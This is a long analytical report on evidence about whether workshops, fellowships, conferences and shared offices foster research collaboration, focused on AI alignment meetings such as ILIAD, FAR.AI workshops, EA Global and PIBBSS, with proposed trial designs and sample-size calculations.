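For these reasons, it was sensible of Boudreau and colleagues to "remain agnostic" about whether such events increase scientific productivity or are worthwhile overall.

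### How many teams keep publishing together

Sceptics have a stronger case if partnerships formed at a meeting end with the first grant. The best test would compare teams that won money at a sandpit with teams that narrowly missed it, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The closest evidence comes from ordinary grant competitions, where researchers form teams without a meeting.

Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, in *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, studied SINERGIA, a Swiss programme that funds joint projects by researchers from different institutions, often in different disciplines. They followed 775 scientists and engineers who submitted 255 applications between 2008 and 2012. The average team had about four members and asked for 1.7 million Swiss francs. Of the applications, 45% won funding.

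Within five years of applying, 71% of funded applicants had published at least one paper with a co-applicant, compared with 61% of rejected applicants. Many of these partnerships were not new. In the five years before applying, 37% of the funded group and 42% of the rejected group had already published with a co-applicant. After adjustment for this and other differences, funding raised the chance of a joint paper by 17 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 26).

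One joint paper is weak evidence of a lasting partnership. Two members of a four-person team meet this standard if they publish together in the first year and then stop working together, even if the other two drop out immediately. The figures therefore show that many rejected teams' plans led to some joint work, but not that the teams lasted.

The study also comes close to comparing funded teams with those that narrowly missed out. The Swiss funder graded applications from 1 to 6, funded everything above 4 and nothing below it, and chose among the 4s in a second round. Ayoubi and colleagues report similar results when they include only applications graded 3 or 4. Some of the remaining difference between funded and unfunded teams could reflect project quality.

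Funded applicants were more likely to publish with their co-applicants, but they did not clearly publish more overall. The estimated increase was about 3%, with an interval from −5% to 13%. The papers with co-applicants may have replaced other papers. However, applicants published an average of 38 papers in those five years, so one extra paper each would have raised their output by less than 3%, which the study could not have detected.

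Writing the proposal may itself have been useful. Applicants, whether or not they won, published an estimated 43% more papers than similar researchers who did not apply. The gain is smaller in the simple averages, about 16%, and each paper received about a third fewer citations a year than expected. Applicants may also have published more because they already had a promising idea when they applied. A reader raised a similar doubt about *It's not the winning but the taking part that counts* (2018), a summary by the same researchers. The researchers replied that they had compared applicants with near-identical "twins" and run further checks, but matching on past publications can't identify people who have just had a good idea.

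A larger study from New Zealand suggests that funding matters more as time passes. *Research Funding and Collaboration* (Davies, Gush and colleagues, 2020) examined applications to the Marsden Fund, the country's main source of money for basic research. The fund supports about 10% of proposals. The study followed 19,091 pairs of researchers and compared each pair's chance of publishing together in different years, so that pairs who always worked well together would not distort the result.

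Pairs who had applied together in the previous ten years were 13.8 percentage points more likely to publish together in a given year, whether or not they had won funding. But when the researchers allowed three or four years for the work to reach a journal, only winning made a clear difference. Rejected teams may have been finishing papers they had already begun, while funded teams went on to do the research they had proposed.

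Most pairs who applied together never published together during the study. Based on Davies and colleagues' counts, only about a quarter of the pairs who applied together before writing a joint paper had written one by 2018. Some had applied too recently to have had much chance. Even so, the low share is a reason not to treat a joint proposal as a lasting partnership, particularly as these teams had found each other without an organiser's help.

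The study doesn't rule out displacement either. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that funded partners may have written with each other instead of with people outside the competition. Gush also worked for the organisation that runs the fund.

### A workshop that raised output but created few partnerships

One randomised trial did count everything participants published. The trial was of CeMENT, a two-day mentoring workshop for women in junior economics posts at American universities. About 80 people applied for 40 to 50 places, and the organisers drew lots within each research field to choose among them. Participants met in groups of four or five with two senior economists, discussed one another's papers and heard advice on publishing, grants and networking.

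*Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* (Ginther and Na, 2021) followed 512 applicants to a mentoring programme from 2004 onwards. Those who attended published 1.6 more papers (26%) before their tenure decision than those who did not, and gained three more co-authors.

Hardly any of these co-authors came from the workshop. Of the 3,161 papers in the data, only 20 came from partnerships formed there. Even if only half the applicants had attended, that would be fewer than 0.1 papers per attendee. Counting only joint papers between participants would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

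This workshop did almost the opposite of what a sceptic would fear, which is that an event creates partnerships without adding research. The advice may explain much of the gain in papers. Adjusting for the number of co-authors reduced the gain to about 0.6 papers, which was only marginally significant, but this adjustment is hard to interpret because the workshop affected how many co-authors people had.

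Everyone at CeMENT was an economist, and the workshop was not designed to find people research partners, so it provides little evidence on whether cross-disciplinary partnerships add to research. But it shows that a funder can randomise places at a workshop and follow participants for years.

### Counting everything participants write

To settle the question for cross-disciplinary meetings, a funder would need to choose participants by lottery from suitable applicants, then record everything that those chosen and those not chosen publish for at least five years, including work with outsiders. It should divide credit for each paper among the authors. Otherwise, if two people who used to write one paper each now write two together, their output would seem to have doubled.

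The funder should also follow the applicants' regular co-authors, who may lose a collaborator when an applicant meets a new one. To see whether partnerships last, it could check whether people who publish together in the first two years do so again in the fourth or fifth year.

The main obstacle is that researchers vary widely in how much they publish. Among the Swiss applicants, output over five years had a standard deviation of about 27 papers. A trial with similar people would need nearly 12,000 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting one extra paper per person. Adjusting for earlier output would reduce that number, but it would remain in the thousands unless past output predicted future output almost perfectly. One extra paper would be easier to detect among early-career researchers, because they publish less and their totals therefore vary less.

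## What alignment meetings and hubs have recorded

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Machine learning researchers build and test these systems, but people in other fields have worked on parts of the problem for much longer. Economists study how to get one party to act in another's interest, and philosophers ask whose intentions should count when people disagree. Neuroscientists try to work out what a brain is doing from recordings of its cells, which is similar to understanding a neural network from the inside. Mathematicians can sometimes prove what a learning system will do when experiments provide only partial evidence.

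These researchers have few places to meet. The organisers of ILIAD, a series of conferences on the mathematics of alignment, trace this partly to the field's history. Much of the early work appeared on two websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, instead of in journals. Machine learning conferences and AI companies now produce far more research on alignment, but most of it concerns near-term problems that researchers can test on existing models. In 2025, the organisers knew of nothing like an academic journal for the field.

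Mutual suspicion makes the search for partners harder. According to ILIAD's organisers, some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy, ignore earlier literature and reinvent known results. Some alignment researchers think academics are slow, too impressed by credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organisers find substantial truth in many of these complaints.

Several groups have set up conferences, fellowships and shared offices to bring researchers from different disciplines together. A programme with a few hundred participants is too small for a trial that needs thousands, but it can record who met, who wrote papers together and who was still working together a year later.

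### ILIAD and its nine papers

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD, held for a week in August and September 2024 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California. The announcement listed sessions on set topics alongside an unconference. The topics included singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn, and agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to pursue goals. Tickets were free, and people who couldn't afford to come could ask for financial support.

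In 2025, ILIAD let participants run the whole five-day programme. It then announced a third meeting for 2026, again for more than 100 people. The organisers believe an unconference is the best way "to release the latent creative energies in everyone attending".

After the first ILIAD meeting, the organisers published nine workshop papers. These are weak evidence of collaboration, because an attendee could have written a paper alone, or with an old colleague, before arriving. To show that the meeting led to joint research, the organisers would need to report how many of the papers had co-authors who first met there.

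The organisers had worried mainly that too few people would submit papers, but enough people did. The papers took more than eight months to appear, which the organisers call "silly" in such a fast-moving field. They had also randomly assigned each submitter two papers to review, so people often judged work outside their expertise.

For the second issue, they planned to finish reviews within two months and pay about $200 for each useful one. They also wanted one reviewer of each accepted paper to write an extra abstract, the one the reviewer would have liked to read first. This could help readers from other fields, who often can't tell from an author's own abstract whether a paper is worth reading.

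### FAR.AI's workshops and seminars

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, runs shorter and more conventional meetings called Alignment Workshops. It often holds them just before or alongside a large machine learning conference, so many participants don't need a second trip. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) describes a one-day meeting of 129 people, followed by an informal unconference. The workshops have since grown. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* reports more than 200 people over two days in March, and nearly 200 attended a one-day workshop in Seoul in July.

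*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises the talks in detail. In one, Stephan Rabanser of Princeton proposed judging AI agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety as well as accuracy. He took the idea from aviation, nuclear and car engineering, where regulators never approve a system on a single accuracy score. In his tests, newer models had become steadily more accurate but hardly more reliable.

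A cross-disciplinary workshop should spread ideas like this one, but Rabanser had the idea before the workshop. The summary covers only what speakers said, so it doesn't show whether any engineer and AI researcher who attended went on to work together.

The only evidence of value on FAR.AI's *Events* page is testimonials, which FAR.AI selected. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin calls the workshop the most productive academic event, per unit of time, that he has attended.

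FAR.AI also holds a weekly seminar in Berkeley and streams it online. Researchers elsewhere can hear the ideas on the stream, but probably few of them meet each other that way. The next events on FAR.AI's calendar are policy conferences in Brussels and Washington in early 2027.

### EA Global and the price of a connection

EA Global is much larger and covers far more than AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs it for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. According to CEA's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, the aim is to share research and to start or coordinate important projects. Attendees must apply. Local organisers also run smaller regional conferences, called EAGx, with CEA's support.

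The three EA Global events of 2024 had 2,870 attendees in total. They cost about $1,600 per attendee, or $1,300 after attendees' own contributions. The 2025 London event had 1,596 attendees at a net cost of about $850 each, according to *A reflection on EA Global London*. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists further events in London and New York in 2026.

CEA's main measure is the number of connections people make. It defines a connection as someone you would feel comfortable asking for a favour, such as comments on a draft blog post. Attendees made about 27,000 connections at the 2024 events, roughly nine each, at a net cost of about $140 per connection. If both people in each pair counted the other, there were about 13,500 pairs, at about $275 each. The regional events seem cheaper per connection. For example, the organisers of EAGxCambridge estimated a cost of $67 per connection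 in 2023.

Connections per dollar could mislead organisers who relied on it alone. In *How much do EAGs cost and why*, a member of the CEA team acknowledges that if this were the only goal, CEA might hold only virtual conferences. The team thinks that would be a mistake, though it has also expanded online. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* describes EA Connect, a virtual event, as the largest CEA has ever run.

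Attendees also estimated that the 2024 EA Global events were about six times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. This estimate may be too high, because the attendees had chosen to go and had just enjoyed the events.

CEA looks for concrete results with a second survey three or four months later, which only 5% to 10% of attendees answer. It has published some of the results they reported. An assistant professor of law met a state legislator, and the two began working on a bill about liability for harm caused by AI. Another attendee met a donor who gave about $35,000 to their animal welfare organisation, and estimated a 5% chance that they would have met anyway. Asking for this estimate is useful because it makes people consider what would have happened without the event, but they can only guess.

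Most of the published stories are about jobs, fellowships, volunteers or donations, and none describes a joint research paper. CEA received few replies, so it may have missed some, but its published figures don't suggest that research collaboration is a common result.

CEA has changed the events mainly to save money, by cutting weekend dinners and negotiating cheaper venues. It also saved about $55,000 by removing one stage of talks from its 2024 Boston event, and only a couple of respondents to the feedback survey thought there were too few talks and workshops. This fits the view that people attend large conferences mostly for the conversations.

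### The one comparison with people who did not attend

Only one of these programmes seems to have compared attendees with people who did not attend, and the comparison did not measure joint research. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who were on the organising committee of EAGxAustralia 2023, surveyed people about to attend the conference and others from the effective altruism movement's Australian mailing list and social media groups. They repeated the survey six months later and used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups had changed. Seventy-eight people completed both surveys.

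The survey asked everyone the same questions about their recent behaviour and current opinions, rather than asking what they had gained from the conference. One question was how many people in the movement they knew well enough to ask for a favour, which is almost exactly how CEA defines a connection.

| Before the conference | Attendees | Non-attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism events attended in six months | 5.7 | 3.1 |
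| People they could ask for a favour | 12.9 | 4.9 |
| Donations in six months (Australian dollars) | 839 | 2,430 |

Of the 20 numerical measures, only donations changed by significantly different amounts in the two groups. They fell by about half among non-attendees and stayed almost the same among attendees. Fodor and Tidmarsh think this result is spurious. Some Australians give once a year, just before the tax year ends in June, so their gifts appeared in the first survey but not the second. Without three such donors, the difference shrank from $1,306 to $341 and was no longer significant.

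The number of people the Australian attendees could ask for a favour didn't clearly change. This is hard to reconcile with CEA's report that people typically make about nine connections at a regional conference. If the Australian attendees had made nine connections each and kept them all, their average would have risen from about 13 to 22.

Probably, many of the connections fade within months, or people count more generously on a feedback form on the last day than when someone later asks them for a total. It is less likely that regular attendees lose old contacts as fast as they make new ones. Even if they gained nine at each annual conference and lost nine steadily over the following year, they should still know four or five more people six months after the conference than they did just before it.

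However, the study was small, with about 40 people in each group. It had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The answers were also unreliable. One respondent reported 200 contacts in the first survey and 100 in the second, and Fodor and Tidmarsh replaced both figures with the group's average.

The two groups also weren't very similar. Fodor and Tidmarsh suspect that the non-attendees were older and more often had professional jobs, but they didn't ask anyone's age. The groups' involvement could therefore have followed different trends even without the conference. And if the conference changed the careers of only one attendee in ten, a study that reached about 15% of attendees would have included only a handful of those people.

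Even so, it is the strongest study of any of these programmes, and it cost only about 4,000 Australian dollars and took about 100 hours of work. Fodor and Tidmarsh also deserve credit for publishing a disappointing result about their own conference.

### PIBBSS and the three-month fellowship

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, relies on longer contact. Its summer fellowship pairs researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature or society with mentors in AI alignment. Fellows usually have a doctorate or are working towards one. According to Principles of Intelligence, they come from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and political theory. The 2026 fellowship offered $4,000 a month plus help with housing for three months in London.

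PIBBSS reports that its 2024 fellowship supported 12 people. Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into components that people can interpret. He found that the components tend to appear together in patterns, contrary to the assumption that they are independent. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, extended some of the mathematics behind singular learning theory. A third fellow had work accepted at a conference on multi-agent systems, and a fourth received a postdoctoral offer.

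Six of eight mentors rated the results at 7 out of 10 or higher, and most thought mentoring a fellow had been more useful than their normal work. These opinions are better evidence than an ordinary satisfaction survey, because the mentors are experts who watched the work for three months. But they had helped produce it, so they were not independent judges.

PIBBSS reports that the research was more sophisticated than in 2023 because the fellows were more senior. That is plausible, but it means part of the improvement came from choosing different people. Experienced researchers would probably have produced good work that summer anywhere. PIBBSS also believes that some fellows would not otherwise have moved into AI safety, but it offers no comparison with applicants it turned down.

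PIBBSS dropped its closing retreat in 2024 because its budget was tight, and later decided that a proper ending mattered more than it had realised. Fellows also wanted a closer group and more support after the fellowship, both of which could affect whether collaborations last. Funding has since become easier to find, and Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* records almost $1.7 million in grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy in May 2025.

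*Why I funded PIBBSS*, by a donor who gave $25,000, describes most of the programme's work as basic research, some of which is unlikely to pay off but might be critical if alignment proves especially difficult. Counting papers after one year would be a poor test of such research. But a programme that expects most of its projects to fail can explain away almost any lack of results, so it has even more reason to track what fellows and mentors do over several years.

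PIBBSS and ILIAD have also planned a six-week residency for researchers in mathematics and alignment. Its announcement, *PIBBSS*, says participants should win funding to start new research groups or join other projects. This target is more useful than most because anyone could check a year or two later whether participants had met it.

### Shared offices

The 2024 fellows worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several AI safety groups share. One fellow told PIBBSS that working there was clearly better than working at home or in an office unrelated to alignment. PIBBSS also held regular events there with other researchers in London. Its report doesn't give the number of joint projects between fellows and other people in the building, so it can't show whether sharing the office led to research collaboration.

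The Lightcone Offices in Berkeley are better documented. Lightcone, an organisation that builds infrastructure for people worried about AI risk, opened them in August 2021. It estimates that 500 to 600 people used them, including guests and partygoers. Rent was about $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000 and contractors $5,000. With about $75,000 a year of Lightcone's own staff time, the total was roughly $1.4 million a year. About 100 people had more or less permanent access, at a cost of a little over $1,000 each per month.

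Lightcone used keycard records to count how many different members came each week. These data show how busy the offices were, but not who talked to whom or what they produced together.

Lightcone closed the offices in March 2023, after interviewing the heads of the three organisations based there and 13 other people. In its announcement, Lightcone cited the money, time and stress involved, and other projects the team wanted to pursue. The leaders also doubted whether they should spend so much on things that "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us". A hub helps whoever works there, and they were no longer confident that this was always good.

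The offices were open for only about 20 months. At the Jussieu campus in Paris, joint papers took at least two years to increase after laboratories became neighbours. Alignment researchers often publish online within weeks, so their collaborations might produce papers sooner, but a low count of joint papers in March 2023 would not have proved that the offices had failed.

Shared working also continued after the closure. FAR.AI, one of the three organisations there, now holds its seminars at its own workspace in Berkeley. Lightcone turned to Lighthaven, where the first two ILIAD meetings took place. Lighthaven mostly hosts events and charges for them, instead of giving a hundred people free desks.

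### Recruitment and shared opinions

Criticism of effective altruism has increased as AI has become more prominent. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

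Applied to meetings, the criticism is that organisers choose people from one community, with money from a few sympathetic funders, and so mainly help its members agree with each other and recruit newcomers. The published results give some support to the point about recruitment. CEA's stories include many people who found jobs or joined fellowships, and a booth at EA Global London in 2024 led 12 people to pledge 10% of their income to effective charities.

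In *How much do EAGs cost and why*, a CEA team member says the events should aim for something like impact-weighted changes in people's plans per dollar. PIBBSS similarly lists career changes among its main results. If alignment is as important and neglected as the organisers believe, persuading a talented biologist to work on it may be the best thing a conference can do.

Recruiting researchers into alignment is a less obvious success for a funder who wants collaboration between fields. A biologist who makes this move brings useful methods, but biology loses a researcher, and the two fields may have no more contact than before. If she instead stays in her department and writes a paper with an alignment researcher, her colleagues and students can also use the connection. PIBBSS describes fellows of both kinds. Liokumovich, for example, stayed a professor and hopes to supervise students in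 AI safety.

There is less evidence that the meetings make people think alike. Fodor and Tidmarsh asked attendees and non-attendees how much priority the movement should give to AI risk, global poverty, animal welfare and other causes. Both groups' answers hardly changed over six months. But most attendees already belonged to the movement, so the study can't show how such a conference affects outsiders.

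In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) replies to critics that the effective altruism movement is more varied than its public image, and that many members, even in AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. The Seoul workshop also included real disagreement. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI wants to make AI systems reliable by treating safety as an engineering problem. Iulian Serban of LawZero argued that patching can't make today's models safe, because the danger comes from building systems that pursue goals. Both still assume that advanced AI could be very dangerous, which some economists or philosophers would dispute.

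Organisers have tried to attract a wider range of people. For 2025, CEA adjusted its admissions standards to let in people with skills the community lacks, even if they had little previous involvement. FAR.AI's speakers in Seoul came from Alibaba and two Chinese universities as well as American companies.

But organisers may not want to give up the advantages of being selective. *My First AI Safety Workshop* is a newcomer's account of a FAR.AI event in London. The newcomer had far more conversations than planned, and thought that people trusted each other partly because everyone had passed the same selection. The same selection could exclude a sceptical economist who knows a lot about incentives but has never worked on alignment.

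## Designing alignment seminars, unconferences and hubs, and testing them

An organiser who wants the sceptical economist to work with alignment researchers will have to plan for it. Studies from other fields suggest how to design a seminar series, an unconference and a hub for this purpose, but the evidence is much stronger for some choices than for others.

In the designs below, "experiment" means that chance, or an outside event such as the asbestos removal in Paris, largely decided who met whom. "Weaker evidence" means correlations, small subgroups or participants' own accounts. "Guess" means that nobody seems to have tested the choice. None of the experiments involved alignment researchers, so even the best-supported choices may work differently for them.

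### A seminar series on one problem

A seminar series could have 24 members, half from machine learning and half from fields such as economics, philosophy and neuroscience. They would meet every two weeks, 20 times a year, and spend the year on one problem, such as how to tell whether an AI system is hiding what it knows. Each session would have a 30-minute talk, then 45 minutes in groups of four, then lunch.

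| Choice | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups after the talk | Experiment | Arranged conversations at Harvard led to more joint grant applications |
| One shared problem | Weaker evidence | The gain at Harvard came from pairs in the same clinical area |
| Fixed membership | Weaker evidence | Synthesis groups with more face-to-face contact published more |
| Mixed fields | Weaker evidence | In Paris, neighbours with different topics seemed to gain most |
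| A joint task between sessions | Guess | No study compares groups with and without one |

The organiser would draw new groups for each of the first ten sessions. Over those sessions, each pair of members would spend about an hour together in a group of four. *Catalyzing collaborations* counts time in a group of N people as 2/N of the same time spent as a pair, so this is worth about half an hour of private conversation. If thirty regulars only had coffee after a weekly talk, each pair would need a year and a half to get as much, even if everyone divided their time equally. For the last ten sessions, members could choose whom to continue with, though this switch is also a guess.

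The joint task should be small, perhaps two hours of work, and need more than one kind of expertise. A philosopher and a machine learning researcher could write one page on what result would convince them that a model was hiding something. The next time, they could run the test on a small model. The task is mainly meant to show people whether a possible partner does what they promised. If the tasks take much longer than two hours, the busiest members will probably stop coming, and the series will lose its fixed membership.

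Lunch has some support too. The Brisbane immunologists whom Stanisic and colleagues interviewed repeatedly credited communal meals and social events with encouraging collaboration.

### An unconference for 60 people

A two-day unconference could begin with assigned groups and then let participants take over.

| When | What happens | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A week before | Participants learn who will be in their groups | Weaker evidence |
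| First day | Four half-hour rounds in groups of three or four | Experiment for arranging conversations, weaker evidence for the group size |
| Second day | Participants propose and choose sessions | Experiment for choosing the topic, but a guess for the order |
| Five weeks later | Deadline for small joint grants | Weaker evidence |

The advance notice comes from Scialog, where participants now know their small groups beforehand. RCSA staff say that people look each other up and think about possible partnerships before they arrive. In the German experiment on choosing topics, assigned student teams did best when they picked their own idea.

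With groups of four, each person would meet 12 of the 59 others on the first day. Groups of 12 would let people meet more of the others, but each pair would interact less in the same amount of time. At Scialog, future teammates had more time together than other pairs, by the equivalent of 15 minutes in a group of four or 45 minutes in a group of 12.

*Catalyzing collaborations* also gives a reason to prefer the short, intense version. In its simplest model, the chance P that two people will collaborate rises while they talk and falls when they stop:

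dP/dt = S × i × (1 − P) − W × P × (1 − i)

Here i is the intensity of contact, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum), and S and W set how fast the chance rises and falls. Because everyone eventually forgets everyone else in this version, a second version adds a threshold. If two people have enough intense contact, their chance of collaborating settles at a higher level and stays there after the session ends. The second version predicted the actual teams better than seven alternatives, though less clearly at the astrophysics meeting, where many participants already knew each other.

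If the threshold is real, half an hour in a group of four should lead to more collaboration than 90 minutes in a group of 12. Both are equivalent to 15 minutes one-on-one, but contact in the smaller group is three times as intense. Nobody has tested this prediction directly. Zajdela and Landry also note that more time together may stop helping beyond some point.

The organiser could offer five grants of $10,000 to teams that include at least two participants from different fields who have never published together. Without this rule, people may apply with existing colleagues, as many did at Harvard. The evidence for grants is weak because nobody has varied the money while keeping the meeting the same. Swiss teams that won funding were more likely to publish together than teams that didn't, but they had asked for 1.7 million francs on average.

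It may also help to hold back half of each award until the team shares a draft or working code. In the six-year follow-up of the Harvard symposium, pairs from the same clinical area who applied together published about 3.7 more joint papers than same-area pairs who did not. For pairs whose areas overlapped only partly, the estimated difference was 0.4. Cross-disciplinary teams may therefore need more help after the application. But Lane and colleagues had only about 30 pairs who applied together, and probably only one or two of those had partial overlap, so the benefit of a second payment is still a guess.

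### A hub with mixed seating

Suppose a hub has 60 desks. The organiser could divide them into five areas of 12, each less than 20 metres across, and assign seats at random while making sure each area includes several fields. The kitchen could go between two areas so that people from both meet there. Experiments support seating people close together, since new neighbours in Paris wrote more joint papers and startups adopted tools mainly from others within 20 metres. The evidence for mixing fields is weaker.

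The Paris collaborations took at least two years to appear, so people should keep their desks for about three years before the organiser draws lots again. The benefit of reseating people is a guess, and it could harm partnerships that are going well.

The hub could keep four more desks for visitors from university departments outside alignment, who would stay for three months. Visitors matter because local people often know each other already, as some participants in the six-site conference complained in the survey reported in *MEEhubs2024*. Synthesis groups with a resident scientist also did better than others, but this is weaker evidence for visits in general, and three months is a guess. Since three months is much less than two years, visitors should probably be able to return for a week or two at a time.

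A hub also needs a rule for admitting newcomers, or it will fill up with friends of the first tenants. It could give 15 of its 60 desks each year to people who have never published with anyone in the building. At that rate the average stay would be four years, long enough for joint papers to appear. A panel that includes someone from outside alignment would decide which applicants are good enough, and a lottery would choose among those who pass. The panel should judge applicants on their work, not on whether they think advanced AI is dangerous.

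This rule is a guess, though evidence from the Paris laboratories suggests a reason for it, since long-term neighbours there cited increasingly similar literature. The lottery would also give the hub a comparison group of similar people who applied and didn't get a desk, which the Lightcone Offices never had.

### A game theorist and a machine learning researcher

None of the three designs specifies whom to bring together. A reasonable starting rule is to choose people who are interested in the same alignment problem but use different methods, such as a game theorist and a machine learning researcher who both want to know whether AI agents can negotiate faithfully on behalf of their users.

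Suppose two people each have an AI agent, and the agents bargain over ten hours on a shared computer. If they fail to agree, the first person gets two hours and the second gets four. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard idea in game theory, chooses the split that maximises the product of what each person gains over that fallback:

(a − 2) × (b − 4), where a + b = 10

The answer is four hours for the first person and six for the second. Suppose the machine learning researcher trains two agents and they usually settle on three and seven. The game theorist can show that the second person's better fallback doesn't fully explain this result. The machine learning researcher can then retrain the first agent to test whether it gives in because its training rewarded being agreeable. Working alone, the theorist would not know what real agents do, and the machine learning researcher might not notice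 that three and seven is a strange result.

An organiser could find such pairs by asking applicants which problem they most want to solve in the next two years and, separately, which methods they use. A game theorist who studies auctions and a researcher who studies how image models work internally might also get on well, but they would first have to find a problem in common.

The main evidence for this rule, from Boudreau and colleagues, is weak. The gain from sharing a room came from pairs in the same clinical area, but only 11 such pairs applied together, and they don't report how many combined an imager with a clinician. The later finding on partial overlap and joint papers points the same way but was not statistically significant. An organiser should therefore use the rule for some groups and draw others by lot, to test whether it works.

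### A trial with four rooms

The simplest trial would repeat the Harvard design at alignment meetings. At each event of 100 people, the organiser would randomly assign 25 people to each of four rooms for 90 minutes of structured conversation. Everyone would then receive the same booklet of contact details and invitation to apply for grants. The trial would compare how often pairs who shared a room applied together with how often other pairs did.

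The number of pairs needed is:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − f) + p₁(1 − p₁)/f] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance test and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The rates of collaboration without and with a shared room are p₀ and p₁, and f is the share of pairs in the same room, which is about a quarter with four rooms. With the Harvard rates of 0.16% and 0.28%:

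N = 7.84 × [0.0016 × 0.9984/0.75 + 0.0028 × 0.9972/0.25] / 0.0012²

N = 7.84 × 0.0133 / 0.00000144 ≈ 72,000 pairs

An event of 100 people has 4,950 pairs, so the trial would need about 15 events, or 15 years of an annual conference such as ILIAD. Even then, the result would depend on a small number of joint applications. Of the about 18,000 pairs who would share a room, roughly 50 would apply together, compared with 29 if sharing a room made no difference.

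By the same formula, the Harvard experiment had about a 40% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it found. Studies with so little power tend to overestimate the effects they detect, so the true effect may be smaller and a new trial may need more than 15 events.

The calculation treats pairs as independent although they overlap, but this may not matter much when collaborations are rare. Boudreau and colleagues got very similar standard errors with and without correcting for the overlap. Existing partnerships are a bigger problem. Previous co-authors are very likely to apply together, and at Harvard they were by chance less common among same-room pairs. Researchers running a new trial should therefore analyse previous co-authors separately.

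### Needing fewer events

Pooling events shares out the work, though it doesn't reduce the number of pairs needed. Five organisers could run three events each, as long as they all used the same survey, method of random draw and definition of a collaboration. The analysis should compare pairs only within the same event, so that differences between a meeting in London and one in Berkeley don't affect the result.

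Inviting more people to each event has limited benefit because people can talk to only so many others in 90 minutes, even though an event of 200 has four times as many pairs as an event of 100. If doubling the size of each event halved the effect on each pair, the trial would need 12 events of 200, or 2,400 people instead of 1,500.

Smaller groups and outcomes that occur more often can save much more. The table applies the formula to the unconference for 60 people, where 360 of the 1,770 pairs would meet in groups of four. All the figures are assumptions except the Harvard rates in the first row. The last row assumes that small groups triple the odds of a joint proposal, which is about a third of the effect at Scialog.

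| Outcome | Rate without and with a shared group | Pairs needed | Events of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint application, same effect as at Harvard | 0.16% and 0.28% | 86,000 | 49 |
| Joint application, larger effect | 0.16% and 0.8% | 7,900 | 5 |
| A call about a joint idea within three months | 2% and 3.5% | 6,600 | 4 |
| Proposal for seed money, as at Scialog | 1.7% and 4.9% | 1,900 | 2 |

The first row shows that small groups don't help by themselves. They put fewer pairs together, so they reduce the number of events needed only if they have a larger effect on each pair. In the third row, the relative increase is 75%, the same as at Harvard, but the outcome is more than ten times as common.

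The outcomes that are easiest to measure are also the least convincing evidence of collaboration. Many people who have a call will never write a paper together, and a proposal for seed money may replace one that an applicant would have written with somebody else at the meeting. Because such proposals are far from independent of one another, an organiser should run perhaps twice the number of events listed in the last row.

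To check whether assigned groups create more partnerships in total, the organiser would have to randomise whole events, with assigned groups at some and only open sessions at the others. If the open events produced ten new partnerships on average, with a standard deviation of five, and assigned groups raised the average to 15, the trial would need about 16 events of each kind. It makes sense to run the cheaper trial first, and to pay for this one only if the first clearly shows that groups influence who works together.

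Following so many people is easier than it used to be. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) used publication databases and automated AI feedback to run a very large randomised trial on research in progress by scientists around the world. It also raises the possibility that AI feedback will displace some marginal collaborations, because researchers can get criticism without finding a colleague. If so, the base rate of collaboration may already differ from Harvard's in 2012, and organisers should measure it in a small pilot before deciding how many events to hold.

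### Matching participants with AI

An organiser with 60 application forms could ask an AI system to suggest the groups. By late 2026 several research teams had built tools for this or similar tasks, but none had shown that its matches led to more joint research.

The closest to what an organiser needs comes from Gu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *CoWeaver*. Their tool looks for people who can fill gaps in each other's skills, not for people who are alike. Its basic score for a possible match is:

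score = gate × [λ × (skill gaps filled) + (1 − λ) × (candidate's needs met)]

The gate removes matches that break a fixed requirement, and λ sets how much weight each side's interests get. A language model then simulates both people in a short negotiation about how to divide the work, and a second score rates how well they would get along. The tool also gives a bonus to people it has little data on, so that newcomers have a chance of appearing on the list, which could be useful to a hub.

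Gu and colleagues tested the tool on 20 invented tasks, each with 20 invented candidates. They used the tool's own scoring formula to define the best candidate, so the test shows that the tool can find people who score well on that formula, but not whether those people would work well together. Half of the second score depends on how well two personalities fit, which a model may not be able to judge from a profile.

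Research on matching reviewers to papers suggests asking applicants about their expertise. Conferences often choose reviewers by comparing a paper's text with each reviewer's past papers. *Beyond Paper-to-Paper* (Pan, Ning and colleagues, 2026) argues that this similarity is often not enough, and uses explicit profiles of each reviewer's expertise instead. Similarity would be an even worse guide for a cross-disciplinary meeting, because it would tend to put game theorists with other game theorists. Choosing collaborators still differs from choosing reviewers, because a good collaborator has to want to write a paper, not just understand one.

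*TaxoConf* (2026) describes an AI system that built the programme for SIGIR 2026, a conference on search technology. The researchers evaluated the programme by surveying 47 people about its quality, some of whom they had approached in person and told how it was made. Respondents gave their lowest average rating, 3.77 out of 5, to room size, and 12 people complained of crowding at popular sessions. The survey didn't measure whether anyone found a collaborator.

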